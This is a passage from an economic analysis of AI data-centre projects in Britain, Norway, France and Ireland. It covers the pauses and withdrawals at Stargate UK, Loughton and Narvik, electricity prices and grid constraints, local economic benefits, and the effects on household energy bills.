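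The complaint about energy has some force. The Next Web puts the price of industrial electricity in Britain at roughly four times that in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland. If the Carnegie estimate for a doubled price scales up, paying four times as much would add about $1.3 billion to the lifetime costs of a 100-megawatt site. That would be a serious handicap, but it is only 13 percent of what an American site is worth.

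The complaint about regulation is harder to assess because OpenAI did not name a specific rule. Journalists assumed the company meant Britain's unresolved dispute over training AI on copyrighted work.

The other explanation is that OpenAI was short of money, or at least wanted to look careful with it. Bloomberg reported that the company was scaling back its spending plans before an expected share listing. IET's *OpenAI halts UK data centre plans over energy and regulation concerns* notes that OpenAI has never made a profit. Investors in a new listing would look closely at long leases.

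British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. According to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*, industrial prices were the highest in Europe even before recent geopolitical tensions raised them further. The increase may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI also failed to reach a deal in Norway, where electricity is cheap. Six days after the British pause, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft would rent capacity at Narvik that Nscale had originally planned for OpenAI.

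Spending restraint therefore explains the timing better than energy costs do. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that has to cut spending will start with expensive sites where it has signed nothing. But the pause does not prove that cheaper electricity or looser rules would have kept OpenAI in Britain.

OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but it may still be interested in Britain. EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* (December 2026) lists the company among the bidders for a former steelworks in north-east England with a projected 1.4 gigawatts of power in 2029. If that is right, OpenAI does not consider British electricity too expensive at a site with enough power.

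Nscale is going ahead with a smaller project with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, which will put up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity into three existing BT sites. That is about what Stargate UK's first 8,000 chips would have needed, but only a fraction of what all 31,000 would have needed. The Next Web calls it a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised.

### AI Growth Zones and their electricity discounts

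Five months before the pause, the government had promised to reduce electricity costs in AI Growth Zones. The AI Opportunities Action Plan introduced these zones, which local authorities apply to host. The first pilot, on a UK Atomic Energy Authority site, was to begin with 100 megawatts and grow to 500, according to Computer Weekly. In November, DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) added priority for grid connections, permission for developers to build their own high-voltage lines, and a discount on electricity.

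The discount depends on where the data centre is. Scotland and northern England often generate more wind power than the power lines south can carry. The grid operator then pays wind farms to switch off and other power stations nearer the customers to replace them. These payments, called constraint costs, are added to everyone's bills. A data centre north of the bottleneck can use some of the surplus, which reduces the payments, and the government proposes to return part of the saving to the data centre. According to *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, the discount should match the saving, up to a cap. For a hypothetical 500-megawatt site, the cap is £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East.

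The discounts could not have helped OpenAI in early 2026, because they start in April 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time, with a review in 2030, according to Mondaq's *AI Growth Zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment*. They are also small compared with the gap between British and American prices. The government estimates that a 500-megawatt site could save £80 million a year, as Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027* reports. The Scottish Greens' *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres bills* (2026) compares that with an annual bill of about £900 million. On that basis, the Scottish discount would be about 9 percent and the one at Cobalt Park about 5 percent. Matching the American price would take a cut of 75 percent if Britain really does charge four times as much.

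Faster grid connections would be worth far more than the electricity discount. The government thinks its reforms could connect a large site five years sooner. A 100-megawatt site's share of the £80 million discount is about $22 million a year. By the Carnegie estimate of what delay costs, starting one year earlier is worth as much to the company as 25 years of that discount.

The Scottish Greens object to any discount while household bills are rising, and calculate that all the large data centres proposed in Scotland would have added £317 to a household's bill if they had already been running. This figure comes from the party's own research and assumes that developers will build everything they have proposed, which they will not. Bambridge (2026), in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem 'speculative' data centers*, reports that the capacity of projects waiting to draw power from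 the grid rose from 41 gigawatts to 125 gigawatts, at least 80 gigawatts of which is for data centres. Britain generates about 33 gigawatts on average. The regulator, Ofgem, has proposed new requirements to remove speculative projects from the queue.

The underlying disagreement is about calm days, when a data centre in Scotland competes with everyone else for power from other sources. On windy days, it uses electricity that the country would otherwise pay to waste. The discount is fair to households only if the government measures the saving across both windy and calm days.

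### Microsoft leaves Loughton

Loughton is better evidence of a British grid problem than Stargate UK is. Nscale planned a data centre there with 50 megawatts of computing power, expandable to 90, with Microsoft as the anchor tenant. Nscale first promised to open it in 2026, then postponed the opening to 2027. The town council asked Nscale to show that the site would not strain the local grid or raise residents' bills, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*.

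In July 2026, Nscale learned that its 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for the opening, according to *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026). It began talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company, about generating power for the site. By October the expected connection date had slipped into the 2030s, and Microsoft withdrew.

Both companies played this down. Microsoft said that the decision concerned a single site and that it remained committed to Nscale (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale blamed a London-wide grid problem and said it was still committed to Loughton and looking for other sources of power. Nscale had reason to reassure people, because it was preparing a $3 billion share listing and Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of its contracts (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly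 quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*).

Microsoft's explanation is easier to believe than OpenAI's because Microsoft kept renting from Nscale elsewhere, including at Narvik. It wanted the chips but could not wait for them. Growth-zone discounts would not have helped, since they do not apply in Essex. Unlike OpenAI's pause, the withdrawal also affects the £31 billion, because the government had listed the Loughton supercomputer under Microsoft's £22 billion.

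Ten days after the news about Loughton, the government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which asks developers to pay the energy costs they cause, invest in the local area, report their energy and water use, and create jobs and apprenticeships. *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Healey, the chancellor, wants more data centres but warned against a "free-for-all". This is only weak evidence against the critics' prediction that governments will weaken their rules to keep investors, because these conditions are compulsory only for "strategic" data centres that want extra help from the government.

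### Is AI infrastructure essential to prosperity?

British ministers have called data centres essential since 2024, but what they mean by it has changed. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The aim was to protect services that already depended on them, such as bank payments and health records, from cyberattacks and power cuts. The Action Plan of January 2025 focused on growth and called for much more compute. That November, ministers told Parliament that Britain had to build that compute "here at home". *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the growth minister was using "essential infrastructure" to explain why construction would continue.

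A country can depend on its existing data centres without needing many more. The case for building more depends on three separate claims that ministers tend to treat as one: that using AI makes people more productive, that using AI requires data centres in Britain, and that data centres make the areas around them richer.

The productivity claim has the best evidence, although estimates vary widely. The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if countries fully embraced it. The British government put the gain at up to £47 billion a year, averaged over a decade. Google paid the consultancy Public First for an estimate of £400 billion by 2030. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu got a much lower figure for the United States. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take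 over within ten years, 4.6 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. The result is a gain of under 0.7 percent over the decade, whereas 1.5 points a year would compound to about 16 percent.

Acemoglu's 4.6 percent now looks too low, because it comes from studies of much weaker models. The IMF's figure is an upper limit that depends on how quickly firms change the way they work. The gain is probably large enough to matter to national income, but most of it would come from using AI well, regardless of where the chips are located.

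The argument therefore depends on whether Britain needs local data centres, and the evidence that it does is weak. OpenAI's announcement describes Britain as one of its top five markets for paying subscribers and for developers, and Britain reached that position without Stargate UK. The case is stronger for the specialist uses that OpenAI listed, where customers want British law to govern the computing. These uses may be important, but nobody has shown that they need gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

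The Treasury's argument is closer to buying insurance, because it worries that the NHS and the armed forces could lose access to compute in a worldwide shortage. It estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. This is three times what Europe 2031 expected the whole continent to have at the end of 2026, and running it at full capacity would take about 18 percent of Britain's average electricity generation. The Covenant does not explain how the Treasury reached this estimate. The insurance argument also depends on who controls the sites, the chips and the models.

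Most estimates of how much data centres enrich their regions come from people who want to build them. techUK, a trade association whose members include data-centre operators, estimated in 2024 that the industry could add £44 billion to the British economy by 2035. Apatura, the developer of a £3.9 billion project at the former Ravenscraig steelworks in Scotland, promises to raise Scottish GDP by 0.4 percent. According to Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland's AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans*, Apatura also promises over 4,000 long-term jobs, but puts the number supported once the site is running at 2,837. The government expects more than 5,000 jobs in the North East zone, including temporary construction jobs.

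Blyth was previously promised a battery gigafactory that it did not get. In *Is Blyth's data centre another false dawn?*, Corner (2026) argues that Northumberland would do better with homegrown industries.

### Where £2 billion would go

A hypothetical data centre with Loughton's published cost of £2 billion and its published size of 23,040 chips shows how the money divides. The other numbers are round assumptions. In this example, each chip costs £50,000, including its share of the racks and network equipment. Half of the remaining money buys transformers, generators and cooling equipment. The other half pays for construction, and local firms and workers get 40 percent of that construction spending. The finished site employs 100 people at £50,000 a year each.

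| Item | Total | Stays in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, racks and network equipment | £1,150m, once | almost nothing |
| Transformers, generators and cooling | £425m, once | almost nothing |
| Construction work | £425m, once | £170m, once |
| Permanent staff | £5m a year | £5m a year |
| Maintenance and security contracts | £4m a year | £4m a year |
| Business rates (tax on commercial property) | £6m a year | £6m a year at most |

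The area gets £170 million during construction and about £15 million a year afterwards, which comes to £470 million over twenty years. If the operator replaces the chips every four years at the same price, it spends another £4.6 billion over the same period, nearly all of it abroad. The imported chips do not raise GDP when they arrive, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports.

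Different assumptions would not change this picture much. Doubling the permanent staff would add only £5 million a year. Electricity, the largest regular expense, would cost about £90 million a year on the Scottish Greens' figures, and that money goes to generators and grid companies across the country. Profits go to whoever owns the site and the chips. At Loughton this would be Nscale, a British company, but at a site owned by an American hyperscaler, most of the profit would probably leave the country.

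In the example, local taxes are worth more to the area than wages, but a government can waive them. In Scotland, owners pay no business rates on a new building until somebody occupies it, and the new tenant then gets twelve months' relief, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland's first AI growth zone*. The owner of a finished data centre that stood empty for years while waiting for a grid connection would pay no rates during that time.

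## Norway and France: building where electricity is plentiful

OpenAI gave energy costs as one reason for pausing Stargate UK. Northern Norway has some of the cheapest electricity in Europe, and France generates far more than it uses. If the price of power were the main obstacle, American AI companies should be building quickly in both places.

### Why Narvik has cheap power

Narvik is a port in the far north of Norway. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, and the north has plenty of rivers and reservoirs but few people. The power lines to the south can carry only part of the surplus. When the lines are full, northern producers compete for the few customers they can reach. If their reservoirs are full too, they must sell cheaply or let water run past the turbines. Because the lines can carry only so much, Norway has five price areas instead of one national price. Cables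 to Britain, Germany and other countries pull southern prices towards the continental level, while northern prices are usually much lower.

*Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility*, a note from the investor-research site Sacra, adds that the cool climate lowers running costs. But Narvik's power may not stay cheap, because a large enough customer would use up the surplus and new transmission lines would carry more of it elsewhere. A company that wants low prices for decades needs a long-term fixed-price contract.

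### Stargate Norway loses OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first European data-centre project in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale would build the site and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. The partners planned 230 megawatts of capacity, with "ambitions" for another 290, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. As in Britain, OpenAI's commitment was weak. It welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", although two months later Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) called it an anchor customer.

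In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay $6.2 billion over five years (SiliconANGLE, 2025) for what Sacra puts at 52,000 chips. OpenAI wanted about half the site, according to a source cited by Quartz, but could not agree terms with Nscale. In April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional chips, of Nvidia's newer Rubin generation, from 2027.

OpenAI says it is "moving ahead" in Norway by renting through Microsoft. Quartz explains that this lets OpenAI use money it has already committed to Microsoft's cloud under a $250 billion contract. This is consistent with the spending restraint that probably explains the British pause. OpenAI's models may still run at Narvik, but the company has no contract with the site's owner.

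| | Announced in July 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 230 MW, then 290 MW more | 230 MW reserved on the grid; contracts for 100 MW of buildings |
| Chips | 100,000 by the end of 2026 | About 82,000 under contract; production due to start in 2027 |
| Tenant | OpenAI, as a possible first customer | Microsoft |
| Owner | Nscale and Aker, half each | Nscale, with Aker as a large shareholder |

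Nscale absorbed the joint venture in March 2026, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the contractor Hent has started work on three buildings and plans to finish in 2027.

Even the size of the expansion is unclear. OpenAI's figures add up to 520 megawatts, but Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) gives 290 megawatts as the possible total. The 230-megawatt difference is as large as the first phase.

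### What Norwegians were promised

Under the plan announced in 2025, Aker and Nscale would "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian AI start-ups and researchers. They would offer surplus capacity to customers in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe, and waste heat to nearby low-carbon businesses.

The priority access probably no longer exists in any useful form. Nscale's announcement of the new Microsoft deal mentions access only for Microsoft's customers. There may also be little capacity left. If each chip uses as much power as in Nscale's plans for Loughton, 82,000 chips would need about 178 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, and well over 200 with them. Norwegian researchers may be able to rent some of these chips from Microsoft, but so can Microsoft's customers elsewhere. The original promise was also too vague to enforce, because it gave no number of chips,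 price or date.

Norwegian law requires anyone building a data centre above 2 megawatts to analyse possible uses for its waste heat and get the analysis approved before construction. NVE, the energy regulator, found that Nscale had started building without one. In September 2026 it ordered Nscale to deliver the analysis by 15 November and threatened a fine, Teknisk Ukeblad reports.

Nscale wants to cool the site with seawater and return the warmed water to the fjord. Narvik's politicians agreed to a study of the plan, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*, provided that Nscale documents the effects on marine life and replaces a children's play forest if construction damages it. Some heat would go into the sea even without this plan, because a 230-megawatt site produces far more than a town of Narvik's size can use. The legal requirement was to find out how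 much of the heat could be used.

Nordkraft, a power company from the region, owns 49 percent of the firm that will operate the site, according to Nscale. This is the most certain local benefit, because it gives Nordkraft a share of any operating profit, whoever the tenant is.

### How much does the price of electricity matter?

Grimm gives electricity prices of $90 per megawatt-hour in Europe and $48 in the United States. A site that drew 230 megawatts all year would use about 2 million megawatt-hours, so at a difference of $42 it would pay about $85 million a year more in Europe.

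Microsoft's first Narvik contract averages $1.24 billion a year, or about $24,000 per chip. The table applies that rate to all 82,000 chips, although the newer ones probably cost more.

| A 230-megawatt site at full load | Per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity at $48 per megawatt-hour | $97m |
| Electricity at $90 per megawatt-hour | $181m |
| Difference | $85m |
| Rent for 82,000 chips | $1,955m |

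The price gap is about 4 percent of the rent. At typical levels of use, the gap would be only $50 million to $70 million.

Delay costs much more. Scaled up to 230 megawatts, the Carnegie estimate comes to about $105 million for each month of delay. A developer would therefore do better to pay the average European electricity price for a year than to wait one extra month for American prices.

Electricity prices matter more when two sites can connect on the same date, especially within Europe, where Silicon Continent says business prices range from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in Finland to 25 in Cyprus. That range is about four times as wide as Grimm's transatlantic gap. Cheap power also becomes more valuable as chips age. If the rent for the Narvik chips fell by 80 percent, the same $85 million would equal more than a fifth of the new rent, and owners would first switch off chips where power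 is expensive.

Norway has been better at offering developers cheap power than early access to it. The opinion piece *Norge har kraften, men kan ikke si når den er tilgjengelig* (Hamar, 2026) argues that Norway cannot tell developers when they will get power, which is what they most want to know.

The date then became even less certain. On 9 November 2026, Statnett, the national grid operator, stopped reserving new capacity for data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest. It also paused pending applications to connect directly to its 420-kilovolt lines, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). Developers with 24 existing reservations had expected to connect before August, but Sævold (2026) found in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only six of those reservations can proceed as normal.

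In *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* (Sævold, 2026), Haakon Bryhni, a veteran of the Norwegian IT industry, called the eight-month pause an eternity in AI. The Carnegie estimate supports his view, as it implies that an eight-month delay to a 230-megawatt site would cost as much as ten years of the gap between European and American electricity prices.

### France: large pledges, few named tenants

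France has a surplus of electricity because the state built nuclear reactors decades ago and demand has grown slowly since. In 2024 the country exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. More than 95 percent of its electricity is low-carbon, according to ConstructionBTP's *La France confirme son attractivité pour les data centers* (2026). But the surplus can disappear, as it did in 2022, when corrosion shut many reactors and France became a net importer.

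President Macron used this surplus as a selling point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where he announced €109 billion of investment. The largest pledges came from the United Arab Emirates, with €30 billion to €50 billion, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, with €20 billion. The French programme began mainly with financial investors, whereas Stargate Norway was associated with an American AI company from the start.

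To speed up construction, the government listed 35 sites it considered suitable, and the grid operator RTE introduced a faster procedure for some very large connections. Silicon Continent notes that Macron also promised a gigawatt of nuclear power for the largest data centre.

Companies pledged a further €110 billion or more at the Choose France summit in 2026, including €75 billion for three sites in the north, according to *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026). Together, the companies aimed to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity, four times what AI World expects France to have by 2031. At full load, 10 gigawatts would use 88 terawatt-hours a year, almost exactly France's record electricity export surplus. Officials and investors warned at the time that grid constraints and permits could delay the projects.

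The sums are hard to compare because they seem to cover different things. Loughton's published cost was about £40 million per megawatt, including chips. The French pledges of 2026 come to about €11 million per megawatt. Data4, a data-centre developer owned by Brookfield, plans a 700-megawatt campus at Escaudain. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* puts the planned spending at €5 billion, which is about €7 million per megawatt. The lower figures probably leave out most of the chips, which the tenants would have to buy. If so, filling the sites would cost several times what investors have pledged.

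The tenants are also the least certain part of the flagship project, a €50 billion campus at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris. Its backers are the Emirati fund MGX, France's state investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia. According to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, the project's website promises space for companies "developing AI" in general. At Loughton's cost per megawatt, €50 billion would pay for about 1,000 megawatts. Mistral is an obvious tenant, but it is targeting only 200 megawatts across all its sites in 2027, so the campus would probably need large American customers as well.

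Little of this capacity exists yet. France has about 300 data centres, but most do ordinary computing. At Fouju, the developers were still holding meetings for residents in the early summer of 2026, after the regional environmental authority had described the project's scale as "extraordinary". Data4 has confirmed its project at Escaudain, where it plans to build four data centres over the coming years. Europe 2031 forecast only about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity across the whole continent by the end of 2026, so at least four-fifths of the 10 gigawatts that companies promised in France must still be unbuilt.

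In France, as in Norway, plentiful power does not guarantee an early connection. Loupia (2026) reports on the French technology site Clubic that data-centre operators in the most congested parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than they need for permits and construction. Phantom projects can lengthen the queue by holding places they never use. One way round the problem is to build where high-capacity power lines already exist. The state-owned utility EDF is setting up a unit to turn the sites of old fossil-fuel power stations into data centres, according to La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026).

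### When a tenant leaves

OpenAI's departure did little harm at Narvik because Microsoft took the capacity. While chips are scarce, a site with power and permits is easy to let again. A general fall in AI spending would be more dangerous, because the replacement tenants would disappear too.

In autumn 2026 investors began to fear that. Gaute Eie, an investment director at Eika Kapitalforvaltning, compared the situation with the collapse of internet shares in 2000 (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026, *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld*). Shares in Aker had fallen after Nscale's power problems and Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton. On 5 November, the Nasdaq index lost 5.5 percent as AI shares fell sharply. The same day, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Microsoft had given up an option, worth tens of billions of dollars,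 to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas.

Nscale's contracts offer some protection because they are "take-or-pay", so the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. But this helps only once Nscale has delivered. Only about $6.4 billion of the $105.8 billion in contracts that Nscale reported in November was active, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). If Nscale misses its deadlines for Anthropic, its largest customer, Anthropic may be able to leave without paying. Delays are a real possibility, since Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord, also in northern Norway, is four months behind schedule after leaks, technical faults and a fire.

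Narvik is also exposed to problems in the United States. Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that Nscale's debt rose from $79 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion nine months later. The company needs at least $30 billion more to build Anthropic's data centre in West Virginia. If lenders lost confidence in that project, Nscale could struggle to finish Narvik even if Microsoft still wanted every chip there.

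Norwegian taxpayers bear some of the risk of a default at Narvik, even though the tenant is American and the owner British. In May, Nscale (2026) borrowed another $790 million for the project from four banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export-finance agency. The deal includes an option to borrow the same amount again for a further 115 megawatts, but the lenders have not committed to providing it.

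Grid investment is harder to reverse than a loan. In Norway, a large customer normally helps pay for the lines and substations it needs, while all customers pay for strengthening the wider network through their charges. If the data centre closes, the other customers keep paying for those wider upgrades. The equipment may still be useful if another business wants to connect nearby, but a line to a remote fjord is worth less than one to a city. If the empty site keeps its reserved grid capacity, others also have to wait longer to connect.

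Long power contracts can also lose money. Suppose an operator agrees to buy 2 terawatt-hours a year at $40 per megawatt-hour, and its tenant leaves when the local price is $25. Reselling the power would lose the operator $30 million a year. The loss would probably be larger in northern Norway, where weak transmission lines keep electricity cheap but also limit the number of buyers, so reselling that much power would push the price down.

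None of this had happened at Narvik by mid-November. Since August, Nscale's order book had grown slightly from $103.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*), and the number of active chips across its sites had doubled to 50,000. A fall in share prices affects new borrowing first, so the projects most at risk are those with a grid reservation but no finished building, signed tenant or committed loan.

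### What else the power could do

Norway has long used hydropower to smelt aluminium. Smelting takes about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the 2 terawatt-hours that Narvik could use in a year would make some 144,000 tonnes, worth about $430 million at an assumed price of $3,000 a tonne. That is less than a quarter of the estimated rent for the chips. But much of the rent pays for imported chips, and a smelter of that size employs several hundred people.

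A smelter also needs cheap power far more than a data centre does. At $48 per megawatt-hour, electricity costs 22 percent of the metal's selling price, and at $90 it costs 42 percent. The same increase adds only about 4 percent to the cost of renting chips. Data centres can therefore outbid industries that depend on low prices if they compete openly for scarce electricity. Hosting data centres in the north could gradually remove the price advantage that local manufacturers and households now have.

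Narvik could not export much more of its surplus instead, because the lines south have little room for it. France can export easily, so it could probably have sold its neighbours any electricity that a French data centre uses, and they would often have burned less gas. Some of those exports earn little because they leave on sunny or windy days, when the neighbours also have spare power. France would lose much less export income to a data centre that reduced its load on cold, still evenings than to one that ran at full load all year.

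Mistral argues that France should reserve its cheap nuclear electricity for European firms instead of selling it to American technology giants, according to *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026). Mistral would benefit from such a rule. Still, if companies built even half of what they promised in 2026, France's electricity surplus would shrink quickly, and a European firm that arrived late might find little left.

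Norway's government plans to license data centres and favour those that contribute more to society, according to Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026). Nscale alone has asked for a gigawatt at Hemnes, south of Narvik, while Norway's record demand is about 25 gigawatts, according to Viseth's *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (2026). Statnett has requests for another 18 gigawatts beyond what developers have already reserved or queued for.

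Reynir Johannesson of the Norwegian data-centre association told reporters that companies will build in other countries if the new policy hurts (Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026)), a warning that critics of hosting would expect. Norway's pause and the threatened fine at Narvik are evidence against the prediction that host governments will give way to such warnings. But Norway is in an unusually strong position, because with 18 gigawatts of further requests it could lose most of the applicants and still sell all the power it can spare.

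## Ireland and Aragón: electricity, bills and water

Ireland has hosted American companies' data centres for longer than Norway or France, although it had much less electricity to spare. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all run large sites there, mostly for ordinary cloud computing, so Ireland has already had many of the problems that other small countries would face if they attracted AI data centres on a large scale.

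### How Ireland's grid filled up

Irish data centres used 7,663 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. That was 23 percent of all metered consumption, up from 5 percent in 2015. National consumption grew by about a third over the decade, and data centres accounted for 77 percent of the growth. They now use more than all urban households, which use 18 percent. These figures contain some error, because the meter records do not label data centres and the CSO has to identify them from company names, industry reports and unusually high consumption.

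Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use will probably keep rising. The CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, cites a forecast of 31 percent by 2034 from EirGrid, the national grid operator. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee heard a newer projection of about 35 percent by 2035 (The Irish Times, *New data centres designed for AI*, 2026). EirGrid's forecast may be somewhat high, because it put data centres' 2025 consumption at 9.4 terawatt-hours, 23 percent above what the Central Statistics Office measured, though the two may define data centres differently.

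Most of the sites are around Dublin because two 400-kilovolt lines, built in the 1980s from Moneypoint, a power station in the west, gave the capital more capacity than it needed at the time. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) explains that data centres have since used it up. Ireland has signed connection contracts for 2 gigawatts of data centres, on an all-island system with a peak demand of about 7.5 gigawatts. Developers are interested in building another 6 gigawatts.

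Ireland's small grid is also vulnerable to sudden drops in demand. When the voltage dips briefly, some data centres abruptly stop drawing power from the grid. This would have no noticeable effect on the continental network, but Ireland has only limited cable links to other systems, so losing that much demand at once disturbs the frequency of the whole island's supply. EirGrid warns that AI data centres could add to the risk because their power use swings up and down.

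### From moratorium to conditions

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid companies to connect new data centres only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator rejected the word "moratorium", but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry, calls the result a de facto moratorium. Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid says no new applications for data centers in Dublin till 2028* reports that EirGrid was unlikely to accept new applications in Dublin before 2028.

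The CRU replaced these criteria on 12 December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the new requirements for sites above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts. A new data centre of this size must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the most power it may draw from the grid and takes part in the wholesale market. The owner must also cover at least 80 percent of the site's annual consumption with additional renewable projects in Ireland, and has six years to get them running. Projects supported by the state's renewable schemes do not count.

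For a hypothetical 100-megawatt site that runs at 80 percent of capacity, the renewable rule requires about 560 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year. If wind turbines produce 30 percent of their maximum output on average, the owner needs about 213 megawatts of turbine capacity. The rule applies to the annual total, so the site can run on gas during a calm week in January as long as the turbines make up for it later in the year.

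The ban on new data centre connections around Dublin remains in practice, although Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* reported that the new policy had lifted it. The policy requires each data centre to bring generators, and Dublin's grid cannot take any more. When a line fails, every nearby generator feeds current into the fault, and the circuit breakers have to be strong enough to interrupt it. Dublin's breakers are already close to their limits. In May 2026 EirGrid therefore described the greater Dublin region as "fully constrained" until it can build more 400-kilovolt lines.

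EirGrid sees room for 150 to 300 megawatts of new data centres around Galway, Limerick and Cork, probably from the mid-2030s. Ireland could hardly offer an American AI company a gigawatt of power quickly, as Leicht thinks a host country must.

On-site generation also moves part of the problem from the electricity grid to the gas network. The CRU calculates that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than Ireland has. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to have difficulty finding enough gas during extreme cold, and that data centres will get cheaper gas if they accept that their supply may be interrupted. Interrupting a site's supply helps only if the site can reduce its work or switch to stored fuel. If it draws on the electricity grid instead, it adds to demand when everyone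 else needs power most.

Ireland's experience is evidence against the prediction that governments give in to keep their American investors. Few countries depend more on American technology companies, yet Ireland largely stopped connecting new data centres for four years. Large operators have since been turning away from Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026), and the industry complains that grid delays deter investment. But the evidence would be stronger if Ireland had refused connections while it had power to spare, because EirGrid could not have safely connected many more sites even if ministers had wanted it to.

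### How a data centre changes other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers the electricity and the network that delivers it. A new data centre affects these two costs differently.

In a wholesale market, the most expensive power station needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone. If wind farms can supply 3,000 megawatts at almost no cost and demand is 2,950 megawatts, the price is close to zero. If a 100-megawatt data centre then opens, a gas plant that charges €100 per megawatt-hour has to start, and all buyers pay that price for the hour. Real prices rise less abruptly, and most households pay a tariff that averages many hours, but the added demand still raises prices. Over several years, higher prices encourage companies to build more power stations and wind farms, which brings prices back down if the companies can get permits and grid connections.

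Network charges per unit can fall as demand grows, because most of the cost of a grid is fixed. The table shows a made-up country that uses 30 terawatt-hours and pays €1 billion for its network each year, before new data centres add 3 terawatt-hours of annual demand. For simplicity, everyone pays the same network charge per unit.

| | Network cost per year | Charge per megawatt-hour | Household using 4 megawatt-hours |
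|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | €1,000m | €33 | €133 |
| Data centres use spare capacity | €1,000m | €30 | €121 |
| Data centres require €150m a year of new grid | €1,150m | €35 | €139 |

In this example, households gain from the data centres if the extra grid infrastructure costs less than €100 million a year. But the saving in the best case is only about €3 per megawatt-hour, so an equal rise in the wholesale price would cancel it.

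Household bills also depend on who pays for grid equipment. *Households footing bill for data centres, new report finds* (Finnerty, 2026) describes a new €100 million substation in west Dublin that serves only data centres. If the grid company recovers that cost from all its customers, households will help pay for equipment they never use. Charging the data centres the full cost of their connection would prevent this, though it would not affect the wholesale price of electricity.

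Data centres can reduce the cost of new grid and gas plants by using less electricity in the grid's busiest hours, because engineers build the grid to meet demand in those hours. They can do this by delaying work, moving it to another site or running on batteries. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) cites hardware measurements in which the flexibility of typical training and inference work was 18 to 55 percent of average consumption. Training is probably easier to delay than a chatbot's answers. Owners still have to be paid for this flexibility, because idle chips lose far more in rent than they save in electricity.

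### Estimates of the effect on bills

The best-known Irish estimate is by Seán Fearon, an ecological economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, who worked for two campaign groups, Friends of the Earth and Beyond Fossil Fuels. For *The Cost of Data Centres*, he used grid and market data to simulate how wholesale prices respond to demand, then estimated how much the data centres' constant load had raised those prices. As in the wind and gas example, a constant load raises prices by making gas set the price in more hours.

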